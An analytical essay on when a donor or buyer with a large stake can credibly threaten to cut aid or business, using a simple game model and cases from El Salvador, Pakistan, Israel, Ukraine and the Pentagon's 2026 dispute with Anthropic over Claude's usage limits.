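Hazelton (2017), in *Take the Money and Run*, used documents of the time and interviews with participants to study the war. She concluded that Salvadoran elites resisted American pressure for reform, and that the government kept power by a war of terror and attrition against insurgents and civilians. She disagreed that reform had saved the government. She also thought chance had a lot to do with how the war ended, so nobody should expect to repeat that outcome elsewhere.

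Other writers support the claim about force. Peceny and Stanley, in *Counterinsurgency in El Salvador* (2010), estimate that the armed forces killed tens of thousands of non-combatants in 1979 and 1980. They think the killing may have prevented a popular uprising, though it also gave the armed left a determined base of supporters. American officers and intelligence officials told Schwarz much the same. The rebels' offensive of January 1981 needed a general strike in San Salvador, which never happened because the death squads had killed so many of the people who would have organised it. A former American military attaché told Schwarz that during one of his many attempts to persuade the high command to stop the murders, a senior officer answered, "We cleaned up San Salvador for you." The attaché found the argument appalling but correct.

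Hazelton and Ladwig contradict each other less than it might seem, because they ask different questions. Ladwig asks whether the government did what Washington wanted on a particular occasion, and Hazelton asks what kept it in power. An army can send a colonel abroad to keep the aid coming without changing how it fights.

But her account is relevant to whether threats were credible. In the game, a donor with a large stake has a good reason to cut aid if it thinks the reforms will protect the recipient. George Shultz and the officials around him thought they would, but the administration's hard-liners did not. Schwarz says most of the hard-liners had no illusions about the Salvadoran military but wanted to let it run the war as it saw fit, because they thought that was the best way to beat the guerrillas. In their view, cutting off aid over human rights would have endangered the ally for the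 sake of a reform that weakened it. Salvadoran officers who agreed with them had little reason to expect Washington to carry out a cutoff.

Salvadoran leaders may also have been right to resist the reforms. Fair and Ucko both complain that studies of this kind assume the patron knows best, and Fair asks whether a client that gave in might have collapsed. If so, even a successful threat could have harmed the donor. The evidence from El Salvador is mixed. The government survived the reforms it did make, but force alone did not win the war either. In 1991 GAO reported that American and Salvadoran officials agreed neither side was likely to win.

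### Why the ultimatum of 1983 worked

Political murders in El Salvador fell steeply from 1984, after Bush's mission in December 1983. That mission came in the middle of a losing war, so it should have failed if a large stake makes threats hollow. Even Schwarz, in his 1998 essay, attributed the fall mainly to American pressure, though he thought a second reason was that the death squads had already killed so many of their targets. This is hard to reconcile with his 1991 article, in which he called past American pressure on human rights fruitless.

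Congress may have been what frightened the Salvadorans, since it had already cut Reagan's requests and Bush was threatening to stop opposing it. But on Schwarz's account, most Democrats feared a guerrilla victory as much as Reagan did, and the next year Congress gave the army more money. The Salvadorans couldn't have known in December that this increase was coming. They could reasonably have doubted that Congress would end the aid and still expected it to cut the aid further, which would have hurt an army already on the defensive.

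The demand was also easy to meet, since Bush did not ask for trials. In the game, a recipient that would lose 40 from a cutoff had to see a 25 per cent chance of one before it accepted a reform that would make it lose 10. If it would lose only 2 from the reform, a 5 per cent chance is enough. So the officers may have thought Bush was almost certainly bluffing and still decided to comply rather than risk a cutoff.

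The army probably had to give up less to comply than it seemed. If the squads had already "cleaned up" the capital, the army needed them less than it had in 1980. And if the CIA's analysts were right that the measures were mostly for show, the army could comply while keeping the squads in reserve. In either case, less pressure would have been needed to make the army comply.

Ladwig's explanation is that the Salvadoran government was desperate for aid and the United States exploited its weakness. This is incomplete because, as in the game, an ally's desperation also gives the donor more reason to keep paying. Desperation makes the threat more effective only if the recipient isn't sure what Washington will do. Recent history may have contributed to that uncertainty. According to Hamilton, who served at the US embassy in San Salvador from 1982 to 1986, many officers, landowners and bankers believed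 in 1979 that Carter had abandoned the Somoza regime in Nicaragua to the communists and was about to do the same to them. They trusted Reagan more, but they had seen an American client collapse nearby four years earlier and may not have needed much persuading that it could happen again.

The most plausible explanation is that El Salvador complied in 1983 because the demands were easy to meet and losing the aid would have been disastrous, even if it was unlikely. The threat could therefore have worked without being very credible, which is consistent with the view that Washington's own stake weakened it. A comparison with other demands from the same period also supports this explanation.

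| Demand | What it asked for | Did the money stop? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certifications, 1982–83 | "Progress", as judged by Reagan | No | Death squads still active in late 1983 |
| Bush, December 1983 | Transfers and an end to death squad murders | No | Fewer murders, some transfers |
| Yearly condition, from 1985 | Legal action over the land reform murders | Yes, $5 million a year | Army protected its officers |
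| Quayle, February 1989 | Action on the San Sebastián murders | No | Arrests within weeks, but little punishment |

Washington's stake was high in all four cases, so it can't explain why some demands worked and others didn't. The content of the demand seems to matter more. The army gave way when it could satisfy the Americans by moving or arresting people, and it held out when officers faced prison. Four demands are too few to prove much, and it is easy to decide that a demand was easy to meet once somebody has met it. Still, the pattern suggests that a donor with a large stake can often get things the recipient doesn't much mind giving.

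### Was it the end of the Cold War?

El Salvador is a better test than most countries of how a donor's stake affects its leverage, because Washington's interest in it rose and fell while the country stayed much the same. Hamilton points out that it had no oil, no canal route and no large American company dominating its economy. According to press reports, the CIA closed its station there at the start of Carter's presidency because it had so little interest in the country. The Sandinista victory in Nicaragua increased Washington's interest. Hamilton thinks any American government would almost certainly have reacted differently to the same events ten years earlier or later.

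By 1990 the fear had gone. Schwarz argued that U.S. leverage "vastly increased" once the Salvadorans saw that Washington no longer had pressing reasons to support them. His main evidence was the Jesuit case, in which a court at last convicted an officer. Ucko also thinks the Bush administration was more willing to apply pressure mainly because the Cold War had passed. Dunning found a similar break in Africa.

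But several other things changed at the same time. The Sandinistas' election loss in 1990 deprived the FMLN of its main ally and made cutting the army's aid less dangerous. According to Ucko, President Alfredo Cristiani was easier to influence than Duarte had been. The rebel offensive of November 1989 convinced many Americans that the war was unwinnable. Six priests were among those killed a few days later. Congress also wrote a much tougher law.

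Washington's goal had also changed, and this may be the most important difference. While it was trying to defeat the FMLN, withholding money from the army undermined that goal. Once it wanted a negotiated peace, withholding money could help, because an army that expected less American support had more reason to make concessions. This change largely reflects the lower stake, since Washington could settle for a compromise only because losing El Salvador no longer frightened it. But a donor that still cared a great deal about a country might come to want a settlement for other reasons, such as exhaustion, and its threats could then become more believable even though its stake had not fallen.

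So the end of the Cold War probably strengthened the threats, though one case can't show by how much. The pressure also had limits. In 1990 the United States pressed the Salvadoran military to appoint René Emilio Ponce as defence minister because American officials considered him more moderate than the alternatives. The UN truth commission later accused him over the Jesuit murders. With a smaller stake, Washington helped to get a colonel convicted, but the army's top commanders escaped conviction.

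American planners were treating El Salvador as a model for countries such as Peru. Schwarz warned that if the strategy was most effective when vital interests were not at stake, it would "work best in situations that matter least".

### The Philippines and Vietnam

The Philippines is the best reason to doubt him. Between 1946 and 1954 the United States helped the Philippine government fight the communist-led Hukbalahap, or Huk, rebellion. The country was a former American possession and, as Ladwig told Good Authority, very important strategically. Washington tied aid to military, political and economic reforms and kept up the pressure, never trying inducement. The government made the reforms and beat the rebels. Byers reports that Ladwig gives the conditions much of the credit.

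The Philippine case shows that a donor can sometimes press an ally it badly needs, though the stake may still have mattered. If American officials thought that the Philippine government could survive for a while with less money, or that it would certainly lose without reform, they had good reason to carry out the threat however much they valued the country. A large stake would then have strengthened the threat. The whole comparison with El Salvador depends on the assumption that officials in Manila and Washington reasoned this way, which should be checked.

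The Philippine case also provides little evidence on how conditionality compares with inducement, since Washington used only conditionality there. Ladwig needs Vietnam for the comparison. From 1955 to 1963 the United States gave President Ngo Dinh Diem a great deal of aid and reassurance and, with few exceptions, asked for nothing in return, although the American ambassador and others wanted to attach conditions. Diem did not reform. If Washington considered both countries vital, the size of its stake can't easily explain why only the Philippine government changed, and the difference in method looks like the better explanation.

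In Vietnam, generous American aid led to little reform. This does not prove that a client too important to lose can ignore its patron, because Washington made few threats for Diem to defy. He had every reason to accept money that came without conditions, whether or not he thought the Americans would dare to stop it.

Washington's stake may have weakened its leverage earlier, by discouraging officials from making threats at all. Byers mentions that Washington tried conditional aid twice during Diem's rule, seemed to gain influence both times, and did not keep it up. If officials stopped because they feared Diem would fall, the Vietnam case supports the central claim, even though Diem was apparently willing to listen. If they sincerely believed reassurance worked better, they made a mistake that other officials with just as much at stake might have avoided.

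## Ways to make a threat believable when the stake is high

A donor that fears losing its recipient can't decide to care less, but it can change other things, for example how much a cut endangers the recipient, how much the cut saves the donor, or how much the recipient has to give up. All of these remedies carry a risk, because the recipient will sometimes refuse even when the threat is believable, and the donor then has to hurt a government it needs.

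### Cutting a share of the aid

In the game, a donor with a stake of 100 keeps paying after a refusal, because ending the aid would save 10 but add 0.2 to the chance of losing the recipient. Cutting only a share f of the aid would save 10f. If the recipient can absorb a small cut by dropping its least useful spending first, the added risk might be only 0.2f², so that halving the cut quarters the risk. The donor's expected loss from that risk is 100 × 0.2f², or 20f². The cut is worthwhile as long as 10f is at least 20f², which holds for any cut up to half. The recipient loses 40f if its loss is proportional to the cut.

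| Share cut | Donor saves | Donor's expected loss | Donor's net gain | Recipient loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 10 |
| 40% | 4 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 16 |
| 50% | 5 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| 100% | 10 | 20 | −10 | 40 |

The recipient would lose 10 by complying, so a 25 per cent cut is just enough to persuade it and a 40 per cent cut is more than enough. Partial cuts can work when the donor's stake is as high as 200, whereas a full cutoff stops being credible at 50.

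The donor should fix the size of the cut in advance. If it waits until after the refusal, it will choose the cut that suits it best, which gets smaller as its stake grows. At a stake of 150 it would cut about 17 per cent. The recipient would lose less than 7, so it refuses. A cut of 30 per cent, fixed in advance, would have worked, because the donor would save more (3) than it risked (2.7) and the recipient would lose 12.

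All of this depends on a smaller cut reducing the risk more than proportionally. If a 10 per cent cut carried a tenth of the full risk, no partial cut would be credible at a stake of 100. The recipient also has some control over the risk, because it decides who loses funding. A government could protect its supporters' salaries and leave its front-line troops without fuel. Bourguignon and Gunning (2016) list this freedom to shift money among the main constraints on aid conditions, alongside the weak credibility of donors' sanctions.

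The cut that politicians are willing to make may be too small to matter. In May 2012 a tribal court in Pakistan sentenced Shakil Afridi, a doctor who had helped the CIA look for Osama bin Laden, to 33 years in prison. The Congressional Research Service's *Pakistan*, a July 2013 report to Congress, describes how Congress responded. The next day a Senate subcommittee voted to withhold $33 million in military aid, $1 million for each year of the sentence. Total American aid to Pakistan that fiscal year was about $1.9 billion, not counting military reimbursements. Senator Rand Paul wanted to stop all of it until Afridi was free, but the Senate defeated his bill by 81 votes to 10. Afridi was still in custody when the report came out. Pakistan could easily have believed in the $33 million cut without caring much about it, and the vote on Paul's bill showed how unlikely a full cutoff was.

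Something between the two might have worked better, but there is little evidence to guide a donor. Cheeseman and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether targeted or general suspensions are more effective. Even a moderate cut is risky. In the example, a 40 per cent cut raises the chance of losing the ally by about three percentage points, and the donor takes that risk each time it makes such a cut.

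### Laws that tie the executive's hands

A legislature can make a threat believable by taking the final decision away from officials who would rather keep paying. If a law stops the aid automatically, it no longer matters that the president would lose by stopping it. But Congress often lets the executive waive a condition.

A law that allows a waiver can still make the threat believable if using the waiver is embarrassing. Let w be the political damage from signing one. The donor then cuts aid if k + b + w is at least pS. With a stake of 100, k = 10 and b = 0, w must be at least 10 for the donor to cut aid. This damage works like the penalty on donors that Candel-Sánchez proposed, with Congress and the newspapers imposing it.

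Pakistan is a good case for judging how large w tends to be. After 2001 the United States relied on it for supply routes into Afghanistan, while accusing it of sheltering the Afghan Taliban and the allied Haqqani network. In October 2009 Congress authorised $1.5 billion a year in non-military aid for five years and attached conditions to security aid. Under the law, now in the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* title, Pakistan could receive no security-related assistance in fiscal years 2011 to 2014 until the secretary of state certified for that year that

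- it was continuing to cooperate against nuclear smuggling networks,
- it had shown a sustained commitment to fighting terrorist groups and was making significant efforts against them, and
- its security forces were not "materially and substantially" subverting politics or the courts.

The secretary could waive the requirement by finding that a waiver was "important to the national security interests of the United States". The law required seven days' notice to congressional committees, but the notice could be classified, which kept w low.

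Relations between the United States and Pakistan got much worse in 2011, when American commandos killed bin Laden in a Pakistani city. That September, according to a second Congressional Research Service report titled *Pakistan*, the U.S. defense secretary and top military officer publicly accused Pakistan's intelligence agency of supporting the Haqqani network. In November, NATO forces killed 24 Pakistani soldiers near the border, and Pakistan closed the supply routes for more than seven months. Congress extended the conditions to nearly all aid. Ladwig told Good Authority that these conditions were so broad that one could always say Pakistan was making progress.

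If so, it is odd that the administration didn't just certify progress, as Reagan had done for El Salvador. Instead, in September 2012 Secretary of State Hillary Clinton waived both the 2009 conditions and the new ones, the first time the Obama administration had waived aid sanctions on Pakistan. Perhaps even a vague certificate would have been hard to defend so soon after the public accusations. A waiver is more honest than a doubtful certificate, but it may weaken the donor's leverage more, because it shows the recipient that its importance outweighs its conduct. The next secretary of state, John Kerry, went further and described the donor's stake in public. When he was asked at a hearing in April 2013 why the United States didn't cut off Pakistan's aid over Afridi, he said that doing so would not be a good move and mentioned nuclear safety and the supplies going in and out of Afghanistan.

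Congress then tried a narrower condition. It authorised $1 billion for fiscal 2015 to reimburse Pakistan for supporting American operations in Afghanistan. RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, reported that Pakistan could receive $300 million of this only if the defense secretary, Ash Carter, certified that it had made satisfactory progress against the Haqqani network. Carter let the deadline of 30 June 2016 pass without doing so, and Pakistan lost the money. Rediff (2016), an Indian news site, reported that Pakistan had received the other $700 million. So a limited cut under a tighter law was credible even against a country that Washington considered vital.

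Making part of the aid depend on certification doesn't seem to have been effective. The Christian Science Monitor's *US-Pakistan tensions rise as Trump administration halts security assistance* reported that Congress raised the share that depended on certification to $400 million out of $900 million for fiscal 2017. In January 2018 the State Department complained that the Taliban and the Haqqani network still found sanctuary in Pakistan. It suspended security assistance until Pakistan took "decisive action", according to PBS's *U.S. holding back security assistance provided to Pakistan*. President Donald Trump had just said that the United States had "foolishly" given Pakistan more than $33 billion over 15 years, which suggests he didn't expect to lose much by stopping the aid.

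Even this cut left the United States some flexibility. A Pentagon spokesman quoted by Ferdinando (2018) said that the $900 million was "suspended, not cancelled or reprogrammed", and officials reserved the right to make exceptions for critical American priorities. But the cut was still in place in July 2019, when the Congressional Research Service said that the assistance remained suspended pending "decisive and irreversible" action (NDTV, 2019). The service also noted a widespread belief that Pakistani governments had supported some militant groups as proxies against their neighbours. If Pakistan's army thought it needed those groups for its own security, it could believe every American threat and still prefer to lose the aid.

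A law without a waiver has its own drawback, since legislators can't foresee the circumstances in which it will apply. It would stop the aid even if the ally were suddenly close to defeat and had a good chance of surviving with help. With a stake of 1,000 and the original risk of 0.2, a mandatory full cutoff would save the donor 10 and lose it 200 on average.

### Narrow demands with a deadline

A donor can also lower c by asking for less, as Bush did in El Salvador in 1983. It helps if the demand is measurable and has a deadline, so that neither side can be vague about whether it has been met or put off the answer.

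But the threat also has to be narrow. In December 2017, Trump threatened to cut aid to countries that supported a UN General Assembly resolution criticising his recognition of Jerusalem as Israel's capital. The date of the vote was known and the result would be public, yet 128 countries voted for the resolution and only nine against. The Center for Global Development's *Why President Trump's Blunt Threats to Cut Off US Foreign Aid* (2017) pointed out that the threat apparently covered every kind of aid to every recipient. One recipient was Egypt, which had sponsored a similar resolution in the Security Council and for which the administration had requested $1.4 billion. Carrying out the threat would have meant punishing several key allies at once over a non-binding vote, and Congress had required much of the spending. Just after the vote, the State Department's spokeswoman said the vote was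 not the only factor the administration would consider.

The Center for Global Development also thought that making the threat in public may have pushed some governments to support the resolution, to avoid looking too eager to obey. The embarrassment of giving in publicly can raise c by more than the narrow demand lowers it.

The donor may also measure the wrong thing. In the early 1990s, the Ugandan central government's accounts showed that it was regularly paying out grants for primary schools. Svensson and a colleague surveyed 250 schools and found that, on average, only 13 per cent of the money reached them between 1991 and 1995. A donor that had demanded regular payment of the grants would have concluded that its condition was met. Checking what happens in the schools is more expensive than checking the accounts, and it is harder still to check what an intelligence service is doing with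 militants.

A deadline also commits the donor to act on a particular day. If the recipient is under heavy attack that day, the donor has to either cut aid when the recipient most needs it or show that the threat was empty.

### Competition for one budget

Money already committed to one country usually has no other use, so a donor gains little by withholding it. To change this, Svensson (2003), in *Why Conditional Aid Does Not Work*, proposed committing one larger sum to a group of countries and dividing it according to how they perform relative to each other. Money withheld from a country that refuses to reform then goes to one that has reformed.

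In the game, a donor with a stake of 100 will cut aid only if k is at least 20. The threat becomes credible if the 10 units of aid would do 20 units' worth of good in another country. Competition between countries also helps the donor judge effort. Drought or low export prices may explain why one country misses its targets, but that excuse is weaker if its neighbours faced the same conditions and did much better.

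Svensson discussed several objections. Recipients might collude, for example by all doing equally little, which he thought needed more research. They might also find it harder to plan their budgets, although relative performance should fluctuate less than absolute performance if bad luck tends to hit them all together. A donor worried about the harm to the losers could put only part of its aid into the competition. He also expected resistance inside aid agencies, because managers would lose some discretion and have to make harder choices.

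*The Political Economy of Multilateral Aid Funds*, a theoretical paper by Dreher, Simon and Valasek, suggests how donors could reduce the influence of their favourites. If several donors decide together how to allocate the money, after seeing what the recipients have done, their bargaining pushes it towards where it does the most good overall, so the recipients compete for it.

Both schemes suit development aid better than strategic aid. A donor that wants to reduce poverty can help one poor country instead of another, but the United States needed a supply route into Afghanistan, which another country's reforms, however good, could not have provided. The donor might also judge the contest generously so that its vital ally did well. If it judged honestly, the ally could come last and lose its aid even in a year when it had tried hard.

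### Rewards paid only after performance

A donor can guarantee the aid the recipient needs to survive and offer a bonus for reform. This reduces p, the amount that withholding adds to the chance of collapse, because withholding a bonus is much less dangerous than withholding ammunition. If withholding the bonus adds only 0.02 to that chance, a donor with a stake of 100 has an expected loss of 2, so it can easily refuse to pay when the recipient doesn't reform.

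The recipient may then doubt that the donor will pay the bonus, because once the recipient has reformed, the donor has what it wanted and could save money by not paying. A recipient that values the bonus at 15 and loses 10 by reforming will reform only if it thinks it has at least a two-thirds chance of being paid.

The American reimbursements to Pakistan worked somewhat like this, since the Pakistani army spent the money first and claimed it back afterwards. But the army was claiming for supporting American operations, while Congress withheld part of the payment over the Haqqani network. Washington saw this as a condition on aid, but a Pakistani officer could see it as an unpaid bill. Pakistan complained of "shifting goalposts" after the larger suspension in 2018, according to The Algemeiner's *US Suspends at Least $900 Million in Security Aid to Pakistan*. CSIS, a Washington think tank,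 notes that Pakistan attributes more than 60,000 deaths and $126 billion in damage from terrorism to its alliance with the United States.

The Congressional Research Service observed that decades of large American aid followed by drastic cuts had led many Pakistanis to doubt that the United States was a reliable ally. Such a record weakens a donor's promise to pay later. A donor that applies its rule strictly will also sometimes have to leave an ally's army unpaid in the middle of a war for missing a target.

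### Israel in 2024 and Ukraine in 2025

Two recent American threats ended very differently. On 13 October 2024, Secretary of State Antony Blinken and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin wrote to two Israeli ministers about the shortage of humanitarian aid in Gaza. They gave Israel 30 days to take a list of steps, such as letting in at least 350 trucks a day, and mentioned American laws that restrict military aid to countries that obstruct American relief. President Trump suspended military aid to Ukraine on 3 March 2025 without a formal warning of this kind, after a public quarrel with President Volodymyr Zelensky at the White House on 28 February. His administration also stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine.

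| | Israel, 2024 | Ukraine, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | 350 trucks a day and other relief measures | Commitment to negotiating an end to the war |
| Time allowed | 30 days | None stated, but the cut came first |
| Response | Some steps, but far fewer than 350 trucks a day | Agreed on 11 March to a 30-day ceasefire if Russia did too |
| American aid | Continued | Washington restored military aid and intelligence on 11 March |

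The letter to Israel had most of the features that should make a threat believable, including a numerical target, a deadline and a basis in law. But the administration itself would judge whether Israel had complied. On 12 November the State Department said that Israel had made some progress and that the department had not found it in violation of American law. The demand on Ukraine was vaguer, but Trump's willingness to carry out the threat was not in doubt because he had already done so.

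The Biden and Trump administrations saw their stakes differently. On the day of the letter to Israel, the Pentagon announced that it was sending Israel an advanced missile defence battery and about 100 American soldiers to operate it, because Iran had fired some 180 missiles at the country two weeks earlier. Israeli leaders would have found it hard to believe that the same government was about to leave them short of weapons. Trump, by contrast, had written in February that the war in Ukraine mattered far more to Europe than to the United States, which was separated from it by an ocean. He also wanted a settlement more than a Ukrainian victory, so temporarily weakening Ukraine harmed his aims less than it would have harmed Biden's.

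Biden had promised to support Ukraine for as long as it took, but Trump cut off American aid six weeks after taking office. Ukraine depended on that aid about as much in early 2025 as it had in 2024, so the change in the president's view of the stake is a good explanation of why the United States became willing to carry out a threat to withhold aid.

It explains less fully why Ukraine gave way and Israel mostly didn't. Ukraine had a great deal to lose because it could not quickly replace American intelligence or the interceptors for its Patriot air defence system. It also gave up little by accepting a ceasefire that required Russia's agreement, which Russia did not give. Israel had a large arms industry, and Netanyahu's coalition partners opposed letting more aid into Gaza. Trump had also won the presidential election by the time the 30 days ran out, so Israel could expect any cut by Biden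 to last at most ten weeks. Even a credible threat would therefore have had little force.

An earlier episode with Israel supports this. On 1 April 2024 Israeli strikes killed seven workers from the charity World Central Kitchen in Gaza. Three days later Biden told Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu that American policy would depend on what Israel did to protect civilians and aid workers. Within hours Israel announced that it would open another crossing into Gaza and let aid through the port of Ashdod. Biden's stake in Israel was surely no smaller in April than in October, but these promises required little of Israel, and Biden still had more than nine months in office and might win another term.

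Trump's success with Ukraine had drawbacks. Ukrainian troops in Russia's Kursk region lost ground during the week without American intelligence, and Russia recaptured the town of Sudzha just after intelligence sharing resumed. The troops were already in trouble, so it is unclear how much difference the suspension made. The effect on Ukraine's other supporters could last longer. On 6 March European Union leaders backed a plan to raise up to €800 billion for defence. If they use the money to replace what Ukraine now gets from the United States, the next American threat will be just as easy to believe, but Ukraine will have less reason to give in to it.

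## The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic in 2026

In February 2026 the US Department of Defense told Anthropic, an American AI developer, to accept new contract terms or lose its military business. Like a donor threatening to cut aid, the government risked hurting itself by carrying out the threat, because its armed forces were using Anthropic's product. Its loss would be more certain than a donor's, since a customer that drops a supplier loses the product, while a donor that cuts aid only risks losing its ally. How much the government stood to lose depended on how much better Anthropic's product was than the next best one and how long switching would take.

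### What the Pentagon had and what it wanted

Anthropic's main product is Claude, a large language model that can analyse documents, write software and carry out tasks with other programs. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

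The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) notes that three other American AI companies received contracts of up to the same size as Anthropic's. But the Pentagon relied on Claude for classified work. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* reported that until recently no other AI system could operate in the Pentagon's classified cloud. Semafor's *Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk* reported that the military had used Claude in operations in Venezuela and Iran, and that an analyst expected removing it to be "painful".

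Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon's work already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on another of its platforms, and asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

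Anthropic argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law was not enough. It also considered current models too unreliable to control weapons without human supervision, and said that using them this way would endanger American troops and civilians.

The Pentagon's objection was mainly about who should decide. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. In a court declaration, Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. This would be a serious worry if the limits ever applied during an attack, when a commander could hardly stop to call a supplier. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the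 case in California, treated the remark as an offer to make exceptions and found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any other role in operations.

The limits were only contract terms, since Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the Pentagon used Claude. But the Pentagon's other contracts gave it a reason to insist. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth had ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, and if Anthropic got an exception, other suppliers could ask for one too. In the game of aid and refusal, this adds to b, the reputation gained by following through, and so makes the threat more credible.

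### Two threats and a deadline

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other vendors. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to all lawful uses.

If Anthropic refused, he said, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from defence procurement, and would stop it from working with other agencies or anyone affiliated with the Pentagon. Alternatively, the Pentagon might invoke the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

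Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, objected that one penalty treated the company as indispensable and the other as dangerous. Some senators called the government's position "incoherent and extreme" for the same reason, according to the law firm Venable's *Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026). Lin later took the contradiction as evidence that officials didn't really fear sabotage.

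The two threats are easier to reconcile than these critics suggest, because a supplier can be dangerous when its customer has no alternative. Thayer (2026) made roughly this case for the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute. He worried about the uncertainty created when a "mission-critical" vendor keeps control over lawful military uses of its technology. But the threats are hard to reconcile under one of the laws the Pentagon later used, which defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system. A government that suspected a company of sabotage would be unlikely to force it to supply more software.

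The more the Pentagon needed Claude, the less reason it had to exclude Anthropic, since exclusion would mean losing Claude. That same need made the threat of compulsion easier to believe, because compulsion would let the Pentagon keep Claude. By making both threats at one meeting, Hegseth showed that the Pentagon wanted Claude enough to consider using the law to force Anthropic to provide it, which made his threat to do without it less convincing.

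Even so, Anthropic doesn't seem to have assumed the Pentagon was bluffing. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which suggests he thought it could leave. On 26 February he said publicly that the company could not "in good conscience" agree.

Anthropic held that dropping the two limits would erode the purpose for which it was founded, so it had a strong reason to refuse. The contract mattered little to its finances. That month the company reported revenue at an annual rate of $14 billion, and the contract's $200 million over two years came to about 0.7 per cent of that a year. A designation could do much more damage because it would frighten Anthropic's other customers, but the company refused anyway.

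### What the government carried out

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, though he gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He also forbade every contractor, supplier and partner of the military to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence.

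On 4 March, Anthropic received formal notice that the Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk under two statutes, 10 U.S.C. 3252 and 41 U.S.C. 4713. Specialists cited in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic at Risk of Huawei-Like Ban After Pentagon Punishment* (2026) said the government had never before imposed this penalty on an American company. The appeals court in Washington later said that Anthropic's refusal had prompted the designation, in an order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

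The government carried out its threat against a company that its forces relied on during active military operations. This is evidence against the strongest version of the claim that a large stake keeps a government from carrying out its threats. But the government also designed the punishment to minimize its own losses.

The phase-out helped the Pentagon most, because it reduced what the military would lose by cutting off Claude. Suppose Claude was worth 10 a month to the military and a replacement worth 9 a month would be ready in six months. With an immediate cutoff, the military would lose 60 over the first six months and 1 a month after that. With a six-month phase-out, it would lose only the 1 a month. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) repeats CNBC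 reporting that the military went on using Claude in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed.

Anthropic could have ruined this arrangement if it had been able and willing to withdraw Claude at once. Trump threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it didn't help during the phase-out. The threat may have been unnecessary, because Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a Claude model once the military has installed it, and the company had already offered to help with the transition. It therefore had little leverage over the government during those six months.

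According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic complained that the Pentagon was requiring access to Claude for up to six more months while forbidding other contractors to use it. The complaint is a good argument against the claim that Claude was an urgent danger, but the arrangement made sense as a way for the Pentagon to carry out its threat while limiting the harm to itself.

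Hegseth also had other vendors, as he had said. OpenAI, a rival developer, announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. By 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other companies in its classified systems. These agreements gave it several possible replacements for Claude, which had recently been the only AI in those systems.

OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon makes it harder to say what the dispute with Anthropic was about. In July OpenAI said that its Pentagon contracts do not allow its technology to be used for mass domestic surveillance or for directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If those limits bind the Pentagon as firmly as Anthropic's would have, the Pentagon punished Anthropic for insisting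 on limits that it accepted from OpenAI.

In an internal memo that a news site published in March, Amodei called the safeguards OpenAI had announced "safety theater", although he wasn't neutral, since OpenAI was a competitor that had just won the business. OpenAI also said that companies should help inform decisions about military AI but not make them alone. That is closer to the Pentagon's view, so the Pentagon may have objected less to the limits than to a company claiming the right to set them.

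Michael was still trying to reach a deal on 4 March, the day Anthropic received the notices. He emailed Amodei about the latest draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." This fits Schelling's account of compellence, in which the punishment continues until the other side gives in. But Hegseth had announced that his decision was final. A company gains nothing by giving in to a final decision, so the announcement worked against Michael's negotiations.

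### Mythos and the June export controls

In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model that the government wanted. It had an advanced ability to find and exploit software flaws, and Anthropic released a preview to about 50 partners. On 17 April Amodei and senior White House officials discussed how they might work together on it. According to news reports cited by the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the National Security Agency began deploying Mythos at about this time, even though the agency is part of the Defense Department. Michael told CNBC in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" and that the whole government was handling it.

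By then Lin had temporarily blocked Trump's order, which left civilian agencies free to use Anthropic's products but did not require anyone to buy them. The government's interest in Mythos is probably the clearest sign in the dispute that it softened its position out of need. The Pentagon could replace Claude with OpenAI's or Google's models for many tasks, but Mythos had no obvious substitute, and officials found a way to work with the company.

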